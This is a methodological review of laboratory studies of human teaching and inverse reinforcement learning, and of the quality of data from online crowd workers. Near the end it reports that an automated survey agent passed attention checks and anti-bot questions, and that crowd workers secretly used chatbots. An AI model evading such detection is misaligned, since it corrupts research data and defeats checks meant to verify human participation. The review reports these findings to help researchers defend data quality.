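# Ecological Validity and Replication of Laboratory Studies of Human Teaching Behavior

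## What do laboratory studies of teaching test, and what would make them valid?

In laboratory studies of teaching, a person who knows something chooses examples or actions to teach it to someone else. The studies test how people choose what to show, and whether their choices match those of a perfectly rational teacher. Some of them examine demonstrations, which are sequences of actions from which a learner is meant to infer a goal, a rule or a set of preferences. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) introduces the idea with the example of a cook preparing chicken. When she is alone, she works as efficiently as she safely can. When a novice is watching, she may make sure he sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat, because otherwise he might never learn that the washing matters.

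### The standard experiment

Laboratory studies of teaching usually put an adult in front of a grid of tiles on a screen. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), the participant moves a circle up, down, left or right until it reaches a yellow goal tile worth 10 points. White tiles have no penalty. Orange, purple and blue tiles may each be safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible sets of rules, and stepping on a dangerous tile loses the participant 2 points. After some training, the experimenters tell everyone which colors are safe and split the participants into two groups. Participants in the Do condition play for points. Those in the Show condition also play for points, but they learn that another person will watch their moves without seeing their score and then apply what he has learned to a new grid, and that the points he earns will count towards their own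 bonus. The experimenters then compare the two groups' paths.

The new grid is essential to the design. If the partner only had to repeat the same task, he could copy the moves, and the best way to show the task would be to do it. Showing can differ from doing only when the partner can learn something general, such as the fact that purple is safe, and apply it to the new grid.

### Why designers of AI systems care

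*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) starts from the problem that objectives for AI systems are hard to specify correctly. The usual approach is to have the system learn its objective from people's demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what a person does and infers a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a value and represents what the person wants. This requires an assumption about how people choose actions based on what they want, and the standard assumption is that they do nearly the best thing for the task at hand.

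Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models the same problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the reward function. This gives the human a reason to act informatively and the robot a reason to learn from her actions.

Laboratory studies test whether people act informatively when they demonstrate a task. Milli and Dragan distinguish a literal demonstrator, who acts only to do well at the task, from a pedagogic demonstrator, who chooses actions for what they will teach. A literal learner assumes that the demonstrator is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes that the demonstrator is pedagogic. A system that makes the wrong assumption will draw the wrong conclusions from the demonstrator's behavior, even if that behavior is good.

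### The teaching model

An example adapted from one of Milli and Dragan's figures illustrates the model. A learner watches somebody walk and wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. He already knows that walking on the pavement is allowed, and he starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that walking on the grass is too.

Take the literal demonstrator first. If grass is allowed she has no preference, so she takes grass or pavement with probability 1/2 each. If it is not allowed, she always takes the pavement. A literal learner who sees her on the pavement applies Bayes' rule:

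$$P(\text{allowed}\mid\text{pavement})=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+1\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac13$$

Had he seen her on the grass, he would have been certain that it was allowed.

Now suppose grass is allowed and the demonstrator wants the learner to know it. She expects him to believe "allowed" with probability 1 if she takes the grass and 1/3 if she takes the pavement. If she picks each path with probability proportional to that belief, she takes the grass with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. If grass is not allowed, she keeps to the pavement as before.

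A pedagogic learner knows that the demonstrator chooses this way. He expects her to take the pavement a quarter of the time if grass is allowed and always if it is not. When he sees her on the pavement, his belief that grass is allowed becomes (1/4)/(1/4 + 1) = 1/5, compared with 1/3 for the literal learner who saw the same walk. The walk is stronger evidence against grass being allowed for the pedagogic learner because he thinks she would probably have walked on the grass if she could.

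The reasoning can continue. A demonstrator who teaches this second learner takes the grass 5/6 of the time when it is allowed. If a learner who expects this sees her take the pavement, the learner's probability that the grass is allowed drops to 1/7. Further rounds lower it to 1/9 and so on towards zero. In the limit, she always takes the grass when she may, so pavement means "forbidden". In Milli and Dragan's figure, the pedagogic human always takes the grass from the start, which corresponds to a demonstrator who always picks the most informative path.

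The general formulas follow the same steps. Ho and colleagues write the probability that a person who is merely doing the task takes action $a$ in state $s$, given the reward function $R$, as

$$P_{\text{Doing}}(a\mid s,R)=\frac{\exp\{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how noisy she is: near zero she always takes the best action, and at very large values she acts at random. The probability of a whole demonstration $j$ is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An observer who sees $j$ then infers the reward function by Bayes' rule:

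$$P_{\text{Observing}}(R\mid j)\;\propto\;P(R)\cdot P_{\text{Doing}}(j\mid R)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to". The observer works out this product for every reward function in the hypothesis space, the set of possible answers that the learner considers, and divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Finally, a person who is showing chooses among demonstrations according to what that observer would conclude:

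$$P_{\text{Showing}}(j\mid R)\;\propto\;\big[P_{\text{Observing}}(R\mid j)\big]^{\alpha}$$

This time the total runs over all the demonstrations she could give. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly she favors the most informative demonstration. The grass example uses $\alpha=1$. With $\alpha=2$ she would take the grass 9 times in 10, and as $\alpha$ grows this proportion approaches 1. A pedagogic learner uses the observing formula with $P_{\text{Showing}}$ in place of $P_{\text{Doing}}$.

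The idea comes from research on teaching concepts by example. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) asked people to teach the position of a rectangle on a board by marking points inside or outside it. Their model favors marking two inside points at opposite corners, since a learner who expects a helpful teacher can draw the tightest rectangle around them. They set $\alpha$ to 1 and repeat the reasoning between teacher and learner until it stops changing, whereas the showing formula above uses only one round.

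The model describes the outcome of good teaching, not the thinking behind it. Shafto and colleagues say that a psychological process without explicit recursion might produce the same choices, so a close match between data and model does not prove that people reason about what a learner will infer. The model is also a family with adjustable settings. The showing formula scores only the learner's belief and gives the demonstrator no reason to save steps, so researchers cap the length of the paths they consider. In the 2020 version, the demonstrator weighs the task against the learner's beliefs. Milli and Dragan write that trade-off as a modified reward, $r' = r + \kappa\,(\text{gain in the literal learner's belief in the true } r)$, where $\kappa=0$ gives a demonstrator who does not teach. Researchers often fit such settings to the demonstrations they want to explain. A flexible model will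 always fit somewhat better than a plain one, and a fair comparison has to allow for that, as the one in the 2020 paper does.

### Three kinds of validity

A study has internal validity if what the experimenters varied caused the difference they found. In the standard experiment, they vary several things at once. People in the Show condition get an instruction, an audience and a second source of bonus, so any difference in their paths is the combined effect of all three. They also see an on-screen message to show their partner which colors are safe, which is a demand characteristic, a cue to the behavior the experimenter expects.

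External validity, or generalizability, is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and situations. An experiment can establish a cause beyond reasonable doubt and still provide little evidence about people who did not take part.

Ecological validity is the most disputed of these terms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives its common meaning as the degree to which a research context is indicative of real-world environments or allows generalization to them. But the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term in the 1940s, used it for the correlation between a cue at the senses and an object in the world, such as between the size of an image on the retina and the size of the object that casts it. He discussed today's concern under a separate name, representative design. He held that researchers who want general results must sample tasks and situations from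 the setting they care about, just as they sample participants from a population.

*The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces how the two ideas came to be conflated and criticizes researchers for dismissing experiments as ecologically invalid without defining the term. A similar dispute arose long ago, when Edward Thorndike studied learning by shutting hungry cats in latched boxes. Mills objected that cats could not act naturally in such surroundings, and Thorndike replied that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything specifically unfit about them. The encyclopedia entry is less critical of the term's change in meaning, since ideas evolve, but it also warns against using ecological validity as a "checkbox" for one's own work or a "cudgel" against other people's.

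Holleman and colleagues recommend that researchers name the particular context they want to learn about instead of appealing to "the real world". On this approach, ecological validity is best understood as how well a study's task, setting and behavior represent the situations to which someone applies its conclusion, so it depends on the use as well as the study. The grid experiment may be quite representative of one person showing another a simple game. But an engineer who cites it to justify the design of an AI system is applying it to a different situation, where the learner is a machine and the objective may not fit into eight combinations of colors.

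Holleman and colleagues quote the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who defined ecological validity by whether the environment that participants experience has the properties the investigator assumes it has. By this standard, a study has a serious defect if participants doubt that their partners exist, because their experience then differs from what the researchers assume, whereas using an artificial grid is not a defect in itself. No learner was present in the rectangle game. In the 2020 grid study, Ho and colleagues paid Show participants as though their partners had done as well as possible, so the partners' actual performance never affected anyone's pay.

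### What counts as a replication

A direct replication repeats the same procedure on a new sample. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different procedure. Both need an independent sample, meaning participants whose data have not already counted in another paper. This is easy to overlook when several papers share a dataset. For example, Milli and Dragan's analysis reuses demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected for their 2016 paper, so it adds no new participants.

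Some methodologists reject the distinction between direct and conceptual replication. Machery (2018), in *What is a Replication?*, holds that a replication is any experiment that resamples the components of an earlier one, and that the debate over which kind is more valuable is therefore meaningless. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about a prior claim, so that a success raises confidence in the claim and a failure lowers it. Many so-called conceptual replications do not qualify, because their designers would attribute a failure to the changed procedure and still believe the original result. Nosek and Errington call such studies generalizability tests.

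Their criterion is useful for research on teaching, but the older terms still have a use. A repeat of the grid experiment that found no difference between Do and Show would weaken the original finding. If a study of people teaching a robot to fold laundry found no difference, most researchers would conclude that the two tasks differ. The laundry study would still matter a great deal to people who build laundry robots.

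A failed replication can also be hard to interpret. Researchers could not repeat Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts, which indicated that nerves act by releasing a chemical, until they realized that the time of year mattered. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the failed attempts used summer ones.

### Five claims

People who cite the teaching experiments often run together several claims that need different evidence.

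1. *People change their behavior when told to teach.* A reliable difference between the Do and Show conditions is enough to support this.
2. *They change it as the models predict.* This takes a match in the particular changes. The two claims can separate even within one experiment: in the 2016 study, people in the Show condition swerved more on the way to one of the goals, where the model predicted no difference.
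3. *The change helps learners.* Evidence for this has to include learners, and the answer depends on how they interpret what they see. A demonstration that is ideal for the model's learner may puzzle an actual one.
4. *It happens without an instruction to teach.* The standard experiment cannot show this, because it compares people who have been asked to teach with people who have no learner to think about. The missing case is somebody who knows that a learner is watching and has received no request to teach.
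5. *It happens when the learner is a machine.* Participants in the Show condition believed that their partner was a person. Ho and colleagues did feed the recorded paths into a learning algorithm in 2016, but this tests whether an algorithm can use what people do for other people. How people behave towards an algorithm is a separate matter.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next, and not every use requires all five. A designer who wants better demonstrations could tell people to teach, and would then not need the fourth claim. But if the system is to interpret ordinary behavior as deliberate teaching, the second, fourth and fifth claims must all hold for the people who will use it.

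## How strong is the evidence that people demonstrate differently when told to teach?

Most of the evidence comes from three experiments by Ho and colleagues, two in their 2016 paper and one in their 2020 paper. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The 2016 paper went online again in October 2026, but with the same experiments and data.

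### Choosing a route to a goal

The simpler of the two 2016 tasks had three possible goals on a grid and no colored tiles. Participants knew which goal held the reward in each round, and each goal came up three times. One goal lay up and to the right of the start, and another lay at the lower right. Going up first or right first makes no difference to the length of the route to the upper goal. But someone who goes right first seems for a while to be heading for the lower goal, so the teaching model favors going up first.

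The watcher can see where she ends up, so it is not obvious why this should matter. Ho and colleagues prove the result for a smaller grid with two goals, X and Y. The proof depends on the model's observer thinking that demonstrators sometimes reach the wrong goal, and that someone who aims for Y but ends up at X is more likely to have taken the route closer to Y.

In an example with made-up numbers, a person aiming for X takes the inner route 45% of the time and the outer route 45% of the time. A person aiming for Y ends up at X by the inner route 8% of the time and by the outer route 2% of the time. If the observer initially thinks X and Y are equally likely, seeing the outer route makes him 0.45/(0.45 + 0.02) = 96% sure that the goal is X, and seeing the inner route makes him 0.45/(0.45 + 0.08) = 85% sure. If demonstrators never made mistakes, either route would make him certain, and the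 two routes would be equally good under the model.

The researchers analyzed data from 59 of the 60 participants, excluding one for missing data. For two of the goals, they counted how often each participant took the route that best set the goal apart from the others. People in the Show condition took it in an average of 1.82 rounds out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the Do condition. The reported test, F(1,57) = 16.17, corresponds to a difference of about four standard errors. The group means and standard errors in the paper give about 3.2, perhaps because each person contributed two scores, but chance is an unlikely explanation either way. People who were trying to teach still took a less informative route in about 4 rounds out of 10.

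The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people in the Show condition zigzagged towards it in an average of 0.83 rounds out of 3, compared with 0.26 in the Do condition (p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues tested for this only after noticing it in plots of the paths. A p-value is only reliable if the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data looked like, so the evidence is weaker than 0.03 suggests. They think people may zigzag to show that they are heading "directly" for the goal, which is plausible but needs to be tested in a new experiment.

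A reviewer of Ho and colleagues' submitted draft asked whether the clearer routes helped anyone learn. The published paper has no learner data for this task. The benefit would probably be small, because an observer who watches the whole path will usually know the goal anyway.

### Showing which colors are safe

In the other 2016 experiment, the colored-tile task, Show participants had to teach which colors were safe. Sixty people took part, and the researchers analyzed data from 58 of them, with 29 in each condition. Each person played eight rounds, one for each possible set of rules.

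The teaching model predicts that demonstrators will visit more of the safe colors, stay on colored tiles when they could use white ones, and go back and forth over tiles to emphasize that they are safe. All three happened more often in the Show condition. The table gives the averages, the t statistic that Ho and colleagues report (the absolute difference divided by its standard error), and the t statistic calculated from their printed means and standard errors.

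| Measure | Do | Show | t as reported | t recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of colors visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 3.27 | 2.6 |
| Share of visits on colored tiles, after the first | 0.82 | 0.87 | 3.14 | 3.5 |
| Times a participant revisited a tile | 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.82 | 5.8 |

Entropy is low if a participant keeps to one color and high if she spreads her visits evenly across several. Rounding can explain the gap between the reported and recomputed statistics for both entropy and the share of visits on colored tiles.

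Rounding cannot explain the gap for revisited tiles. With the printed standard errors of 0.22 for Show and 0.03 for Do, t is at least 5.5 however the numbers were rounded. The conference proceedings and the copy posted in 2026 contain the same figures, so the gap is not a copying error in one of them.

The most likely explanation is that the standard error for Show is wrong and the t statistic is right. The paper reports 28.3 degrees of freedom for this test. Fractional values come from a version of the t-test that adjusts for unequal spread between groups. With 29 people per group, the printed standard errors would give at least 28.7 degrees of freedom, not 28.3. A Show standard error of about 0.45 would give both t = 2.82 and 28.3 degrees of freedom.

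The difference is still statistically significant, but the average probably does not describe a typical participant. A standard error of 0.45 implies a standard deviation of about 2.4, which is large for a count that averages 1.38 and cannot go below zero. So a few people probably did most of the looping, and many did little or none.

There are other slips. Two reviewers noticed that some numbers in the draft contradicted the text. One quoted the means as 0.82 for Show and 0.87 for Do, and the published paper reverses these. The paper also reports t = 0.026 with p = 0.80 for the points participants won, but that p-value corresponds to t = 0.26. None of these errors overturns a result, and the researchers later made their data and code public, so anyone can check.

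The effects are fairly large, roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations based on the reported statistics. But with 29 people per group, the margin of error is about half a standard deviation, so the true effects could be modest or very large. In the 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the same 58 people with a method that allows for differences between individuals and between sets of rules. They again found that the Show group spent more of their time on colored tiles, and the difference was more than five standard errors.

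The two groups won about the same number of points. This isn't very surprising because, as one of the reviewers pointed out, a long path over safe colored tiles earns exactly as much as a short one. The experiment therefore shows that people will give extra information when doing so takes more time but loses them no points.

### Does the teaching model explain the difference?

The teaching model could fit the Show group better simply because it is more flexible. In 2016, Ho and colleagues fitted the models separately to each of the 16 combinations of condition and set of rules. The planning model, which describes someone who only does the task, had one adjustable number, $\lambda$, for how noisy the person's behavior is. The teaching model had four: $\lambda$, the strength of teaching $\alpha$, the longest path considered, and the lowest probability at which a path still counted. Over the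 whole dataset, the teaching model had 64 adjustable numbers and the planning model had 16, and the researchers applied no penalty for the extra ones.

The fitted values are also hard to take literally. In the Show condition, $\alpha$ was 1 for five of the eight sets of rules, but 5, 10 and 20 for the others. The same 29 people produced all the demonstrations, and they probably didn't care so much more about informativeness when a different color was dangerous. The fitting method chose the values with the highest median likelihood, so the results reflect a typical participant and may describe unusual ones badly.

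Still, flexibility cannot fully explain the teaching model's better fit in the Show condition, because the planning model fitted the Do group better despite having fewer adjustable parameters. The planning model can also represent more random behavior in the Show condition, a possibility one reviewer suggested, by increasing $\lambda$, but it still did worse than the teaching model there.

The later papers use a better test. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) models a demonstrator who values both earning points and changing the observer's beliefs. If she thinks the observer takes her moves to be random, nothing she does can change his beliefs, and the teaching model becomes the same as the planning model.

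This makes the planning model a special case of the teaching model, or "nested" in it. The teaching model can therefore never fit worse, and statisticians know how much better it should fit by chance alone. For each set of rules, the 2018 paper tested whether the improvement was larger than chance would explain. It rejected the planning model in seven of eight cases for the Show group and one of eight for the Do group. With a 5% threshold, one false positive in eight tests is not unusual.

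In the 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues fitted the planning model and the teaching model, which has three extra parameters, to each person separately. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, and it would average about 3 per person if the extra parameters were useless. It averaged 3.47 in the Do group and 13.50 in the Show group. Summed over the 29 people in each group, it was 100.78 for Do (p = 0.15) and 391.60 for Show (p < 10⁻³⁹). The planning model is therefore an adequate description of people who are just doing the task, but not of people who are showing it.

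The nested test deals with the problem of flexibility, but it only shows that the planning model is wrong for the Show group. People who followed a simple rule, such as "step on every safe color at least once", would also depart from the planning model. Separating these explanations would require comparing the teaching model with such rules, which the nested test does not do.

Some of the finer results in the 2020 paper are weaker. Two fitted parameters, the strength of a person's goal to communicate and how informative she thinks her actions are, were correlated in the Show group (r = 0.50) but not significantly in the Do group (r = 0.27). Ho and colleagues conclude that the two are coupled when people teach, but the correlations differ by only about one standard error, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

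### When showing costs something

Experiment 2 in the 2020 paper is a tougher test because participants lost points for informative actions. They earned 50 points for reaching a goal, and lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper tiles" moved the player either one tile or two. The chance of moving two was three quarters if the jumpers were strong and one quarter if they were weak. Ho and colleagues assigned 39 people to the Do condition and 41 to the Show condition. Everyone knew whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and people in the Show condition had to convey this to a partner. They won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

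Suppose a red tile comes right after a green one. With strong jumpers, the player lands on red a quarter of the time, so she loses an average of 2.5 points per jump. With weak jumpers, she loses 7.5. If walking around takes four extra steps, a player who only wants points should jump with strong jumpers and walk around with weak ones. An observer who understands this and sees her try to jump over red can infer that she expects to succeed, even if she fails.

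This lets the researchers compare two teaching models. In the full model, the demonstrator thinks the observer reasons about what she is trying to do. In the reduced model, she thinks he only watches what the tiles do, so he would learn no more from a jump over red than from a jump over a harmless tile. Both models predict teachers will jump more often than people who are just playing. Only the full model predicts they will take more risky jumps.

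People in the Show condition made about 0.7 more jumps per round, and a larger share of their jumps were risky. Both differences were more than four times their standard errors. The researchers also concluded from a model comparison that the full model predicts risky jumps better than the reduced one. This is stronger evidence for the full model than the colored-tile task provides, because the reduced model is also a model of teaching.

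The nested test rejected the planning model for the Show group, as expected, but also for the Do group, where the statistic was 174.27 on 117 degrees of freedom. (The paper gives p < 0.0001, but the value for these numbers is closer to 0.0005.) The average statistic per person was about 4.5 for Do and 32.4 for Show, compared with 3 expected by chance.

People in the Do condition were probably not teaching, since they had no partner. The teaching model's extra parameters can fit any regular departure from perfect planning. For example, participants had just spent 16 practice rounds finding out whether jumpers were strong or weak, and some may have kept experimenting. So a good fit is not enough to show that someone is teaching. The evidence is the very large gap between the two groups. When the researchers randomly shuffled people between the groups 10,000 times, no shuffle produced a gap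 as large as the real one.

The parameter for communicative goals was again higher in the Show group, but this time the informativeness parameter showed no difference. The paper reports using a signed-rank test for these comparisons, which needs paired data. Separate groups of 41 and 39 people can't be paired, so this was presumably the rank-sum test for unpaired data.

### Do learners benefit?

In 2018, Ho and colleagues used the 464 recordings from the colored-tile task to test whether people learn more from Show demonstrations. New participants each watched one demonstration, then judged whether each of the three colors was safe and how confident they were. They gained 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 5 cents for each wrong one. Half of the participants also heard that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colors were safe. Two people watched each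 demonstration under each instruction, about 1,850 in all.

Observers learned more from the Show demonstrations. The paper describes this as "increasing accuracy by 1.5 times", but the figure comes from a logistic regression and multiplies the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), not the accuracy itself. For example, if observers of Do demonstrations were right 70% of the time, their odds would be 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 3.5, or an accuracy of about 78%, which is much less than a 50% improvement.

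Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to teach helped much less. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.14, which would raise an accuracy of 70% to about 73%, and this effect was only just statistically significant. It also made observers about 3.6 points more confident on a scale of 0 to 100, roughly as much as seeing a Show demonstration did. The observer study in the 2020 paper uses the same data, so it is not a second test.

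The jumper-tile task did have new observers. Ho and colleagues recruited 320 people, and each of them watched all 16 rounds by one demonstrator and judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak in each round. Show demonstrations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.31, which would take an accuracy of 70% to 84%. (The regression coefficient in the paper, 0.90, actually corresponds to 2.46, but the difference in accuracy is less than one percentage point.)

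The jumper-tile analysis probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Four people watched each demonstrator, so an especially clear demonstrator would help all four do well. The researchers adjusted for this in the colored-tile study, but the adjustments they list for the jumper-tile study do not include the demonstrator. Even in the worst case, where the four observers count as only one, the standard error would double and the effect would be about 2.5 standard errors instead of 5, which is still significant.

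Telling the jumper-tile observers that their partner was trying to teach made no difference to their accuracy (p = 0.90) or confidence. Ho and colleagues suggest that the observers had little room to improve because they were choosing between only two possibilities instead of eight. Their simulated observers hardly benefited either. The framing mattered much more in a study of young children that they discuss. Four-year-olds watched an adult put a magnetic block on some paperclips, then played with identical-looking blocks that were not magnetic. They tried harder to pick up paperclips if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if he had used the magnet on purpose without talking to them. Three-year-olds showed no such pattern. But the researchers scripted the adult's actions, so the study is evidence about how children interpret teaching, not how people teach.

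An algorithm can also benefit from teaching demonstrations, even if it takes them literally and doesn't account for the demonstrator's intent to teach. In 2016, Ho and colleagues gave the colored-tile demonstrations to a standard algorithm called maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts the value of each color until the observed path is as probable as possible. If someone goes out of her way to cross purple tiles, the algorithm infers that purple is not costly.

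The algorithm's estimates were closer to the true reward functions when it learned from the Show group than from the Do group. Each group had 29 demonstrators, who each gave one demonstration per set of rules. The paper shows the result in a chart but does not report a significance test, so it is hard to say how much the result would vary with other demonstrators. The task was also easy for the algorithm because the researchers told it which features could matter and that colored tiles could never be worth more than zero.

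In the 2020 paper, three simulated observers also learned more from the Show demonstrations: a literal learner, a pedagogic learner, and one that was uncertain whether the demonstrator was teaching. The uncertain observer also assigned a higher probability to people in the Show condition trying to inform it.

### Which claims the experiments support

The experiments strongly support claim 1, that people change their behavior when told to teach. The effect appeared in three tasks with 197 demonstrators in total, and the main differences are too large to be due to chance. The errors in the statistics do not change this conclusion. The size of the effect is uncertain because the groups were small and the looping results may depend on a few people.

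Claim 2, that people change their demonstrations as the models predict, has moderate support. People chose clearer routes, visited more safe colors and took risky jumps, and the nested tests show that the planning model cannot explain these changes. The risky jumps are the best evidence because a simpler teaching model did not predict them. However, nobody predicted the swerving, the 2016 parameters varied implausibly, and the teaching model also fitted the behavior of people in the jumper-tile task who had nobody to teach. The evidence that the models predict the direction of the changes is stronger than the evidence that they describe how people choose.

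Claim 3, that the change helps learners, has good support for the two tasks that tested human learners. The benefit was modest for colored tiles and larger for jumper tiles, and most of it came from the demonstrations themselves. Learners gained little or nothing from knowing that someone was trying to teach them.

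## Who takes part in online teaching experiments, and can their data be trusted?

The 197 demonstrators in Ho and colleagues' three experiments were Mechanical Turk workers who played a browser game for money. In the colored-tile task, they earned $1.00 for taking part and 2 cents a point. A round without mistakes was worth 10 points, or 20 cents, and each step on a dangerous tile cost 4 cents.

The participants had no expertise in what they taught. They only had to convey which of three colors were safe, and they could read the answer off the screen. They had practiced on eight pairs of rounds. In each pair, they learned by trial and error which colors lost them points, then applied this to a new grid without feedback. The practice probably made them better teachers, because they had just faced much the same problem as their partner. Most people who teach a skill learned it long ago and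 may have forgotten what a beginner doesn't know. But the participants never met their partner, so they couldn't answer questions or notice hesitation.

The 2020 paper reports the sex of the 320 people who watched the jumper-tile demonstrations (150 women, 168 men and 2 neither), but only the number of demonstrators and the website they came from. Earlier research on Mechanical Turk gives a rough idea of who they were. According to the summary in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, its workers were demographically diverse but leaned liberal, and very few were older adults. Political views probably don't affect how people walk over colored tiles, but the shortage of older adults matters more if the conclusion is about teachers in general.

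Many workers have taken part in a lot of studies, and the usual quality filters require experience. For example, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) accepted only Mechanical Turk workers with at least 100 approved tasks. This could be a problem for teaching experiments, because someone who has already been in a Show condition may guess what the researchers want when she sees a similar grid.

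### How attentive are online participants?

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, compared participants from five sources: Mechanical Turk, the research platform Prolific, CloudResearch (which screens Mechanical Turk workers), the survey company Qualtrics, and a pool of undergraduates, whom psychologists traditionally rely on. People from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than the others, including the undergraduates, to pass attention checks, follow instructions, remember what they had read and work slowly enough to read every question.

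The choice of participants seems to affect data quality more than whether they are tested in a laboratory or online, according to *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*. In that study, students at the University of Geneva did the same memory task either in a laboratory or online, and workers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific also did it online. In the laboratory, 87.6% of participants produced data that passed all the quality criteria (95% confidence interval 73.9% to 94.5%).

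Data quality on Mechanical Turk got worse over time. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, report that CloudResearch assessed about 165,000 workers and blocked about 65,000 (39%). Several of the coauthors work for CloudResearch, which benefits if researchers distrust the unscreened pool, but Douglas and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. Hauser and colleagues also say that requiring a 95% approval rating no longer protects data quality, probably because researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study, so careless workers rarely get the rejections that would lower their rating.

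Some of the bad data come from organized fraud. Leib Litman, one of Hauser's co-authors, describes social networks where people share ways to get into paid surveys, and Facebook posts where they trade Mechanical Turk worker IDs, in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He says many apparent bots are people in other countries who speak little English. In a teaching experiment, such a person could play the game well but not understand the message about showing a partner which colors are safe.

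Researchers can do a lot to make online data trustworthy. One team found that only 2.6% of its participants were usable, but Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, argue that this figure is unusually low and that researchers, not platforms, are responsible for checking their data. Even a good platform does not guarantee reliable data. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* documents irregularities on Prolific too.

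Ho and colleagues report excluding only three people, all for missing data. They kept people who took more than 25 steps in a round, who may have been very keen to teach or may not have been paying attention. One advantage of keeping nearly everyone is that the researchers couldn't have produced the result by choosing whom to drop.

The colored-tile data date from 2016 or earlier, before what Hauser and colleagues call the "bot crisis of 2018". The researchers may have collected the jumper-tile data after the crisis began, since that study's ethics approval number begins with 2017 and the paper came out in December 2020. Still, people who ignored the instructions or pressed keys at random would be unlikely to produce the Show group's risky jumps and clearer demonstrations.

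### Language models and automated agents

Ho and colleagues collected all their demonstrations before ChatGPT existed, so language models can't have contaminated them. Anyone repeating the experiments today has to consider that participants might use a language model.

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written years earlier, and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found that about a third of 168 Prolific workers also used one. In a larger follow-up, asking workers directly not to use a language model and showing them the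 abstract as an image cut the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards isn't a reliable check, since only 11 of the 31 who gave themselves away, for example by finishing too quickly or pasting in pieces of the ChatGPT page, admitted it.

The researchers had picked a task where they expected a lot of language model use, since summarizing is tedious for people and easy for the models. Xu and Malkin used a more ordinary survey, about drones and privacy, in July and August 2025. They judged from copying, pasting and other browser events that under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for at least one written answer. They had only about 50 people per group and no way to confirm their judgments, but a gap that large is not due to chance. All of these workers had approval ratings above 98%.

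*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a similar figure for Prolific. Keystroke records from 928 people in mid-2025 suggested that about 9% had outsourced their answers, despite measures to deter them. Higher figures usually rest on weaker evidence. For example, in a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of the Prolific participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. People also copy for other reasons, so 45% is best read as an upper limit.

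An automated agent goes further and completes the whole study. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of attention checks. It also got past logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are designed to catch machines by asking for things that a machine can do and most people can't. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey is much easier than keeping up a convincing account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behavior over time. They also point out that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply.

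The best evidence on how many AI agents take part comes from two 2026 studies whose results disagree. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, led by Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The team's detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else. The flagged responses were poor and looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of language models. Differences in quality between human participants on different kinds of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents. In a pilot test, the detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by people. But Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, and Westwood notes in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that outsiders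 can't check the detector.

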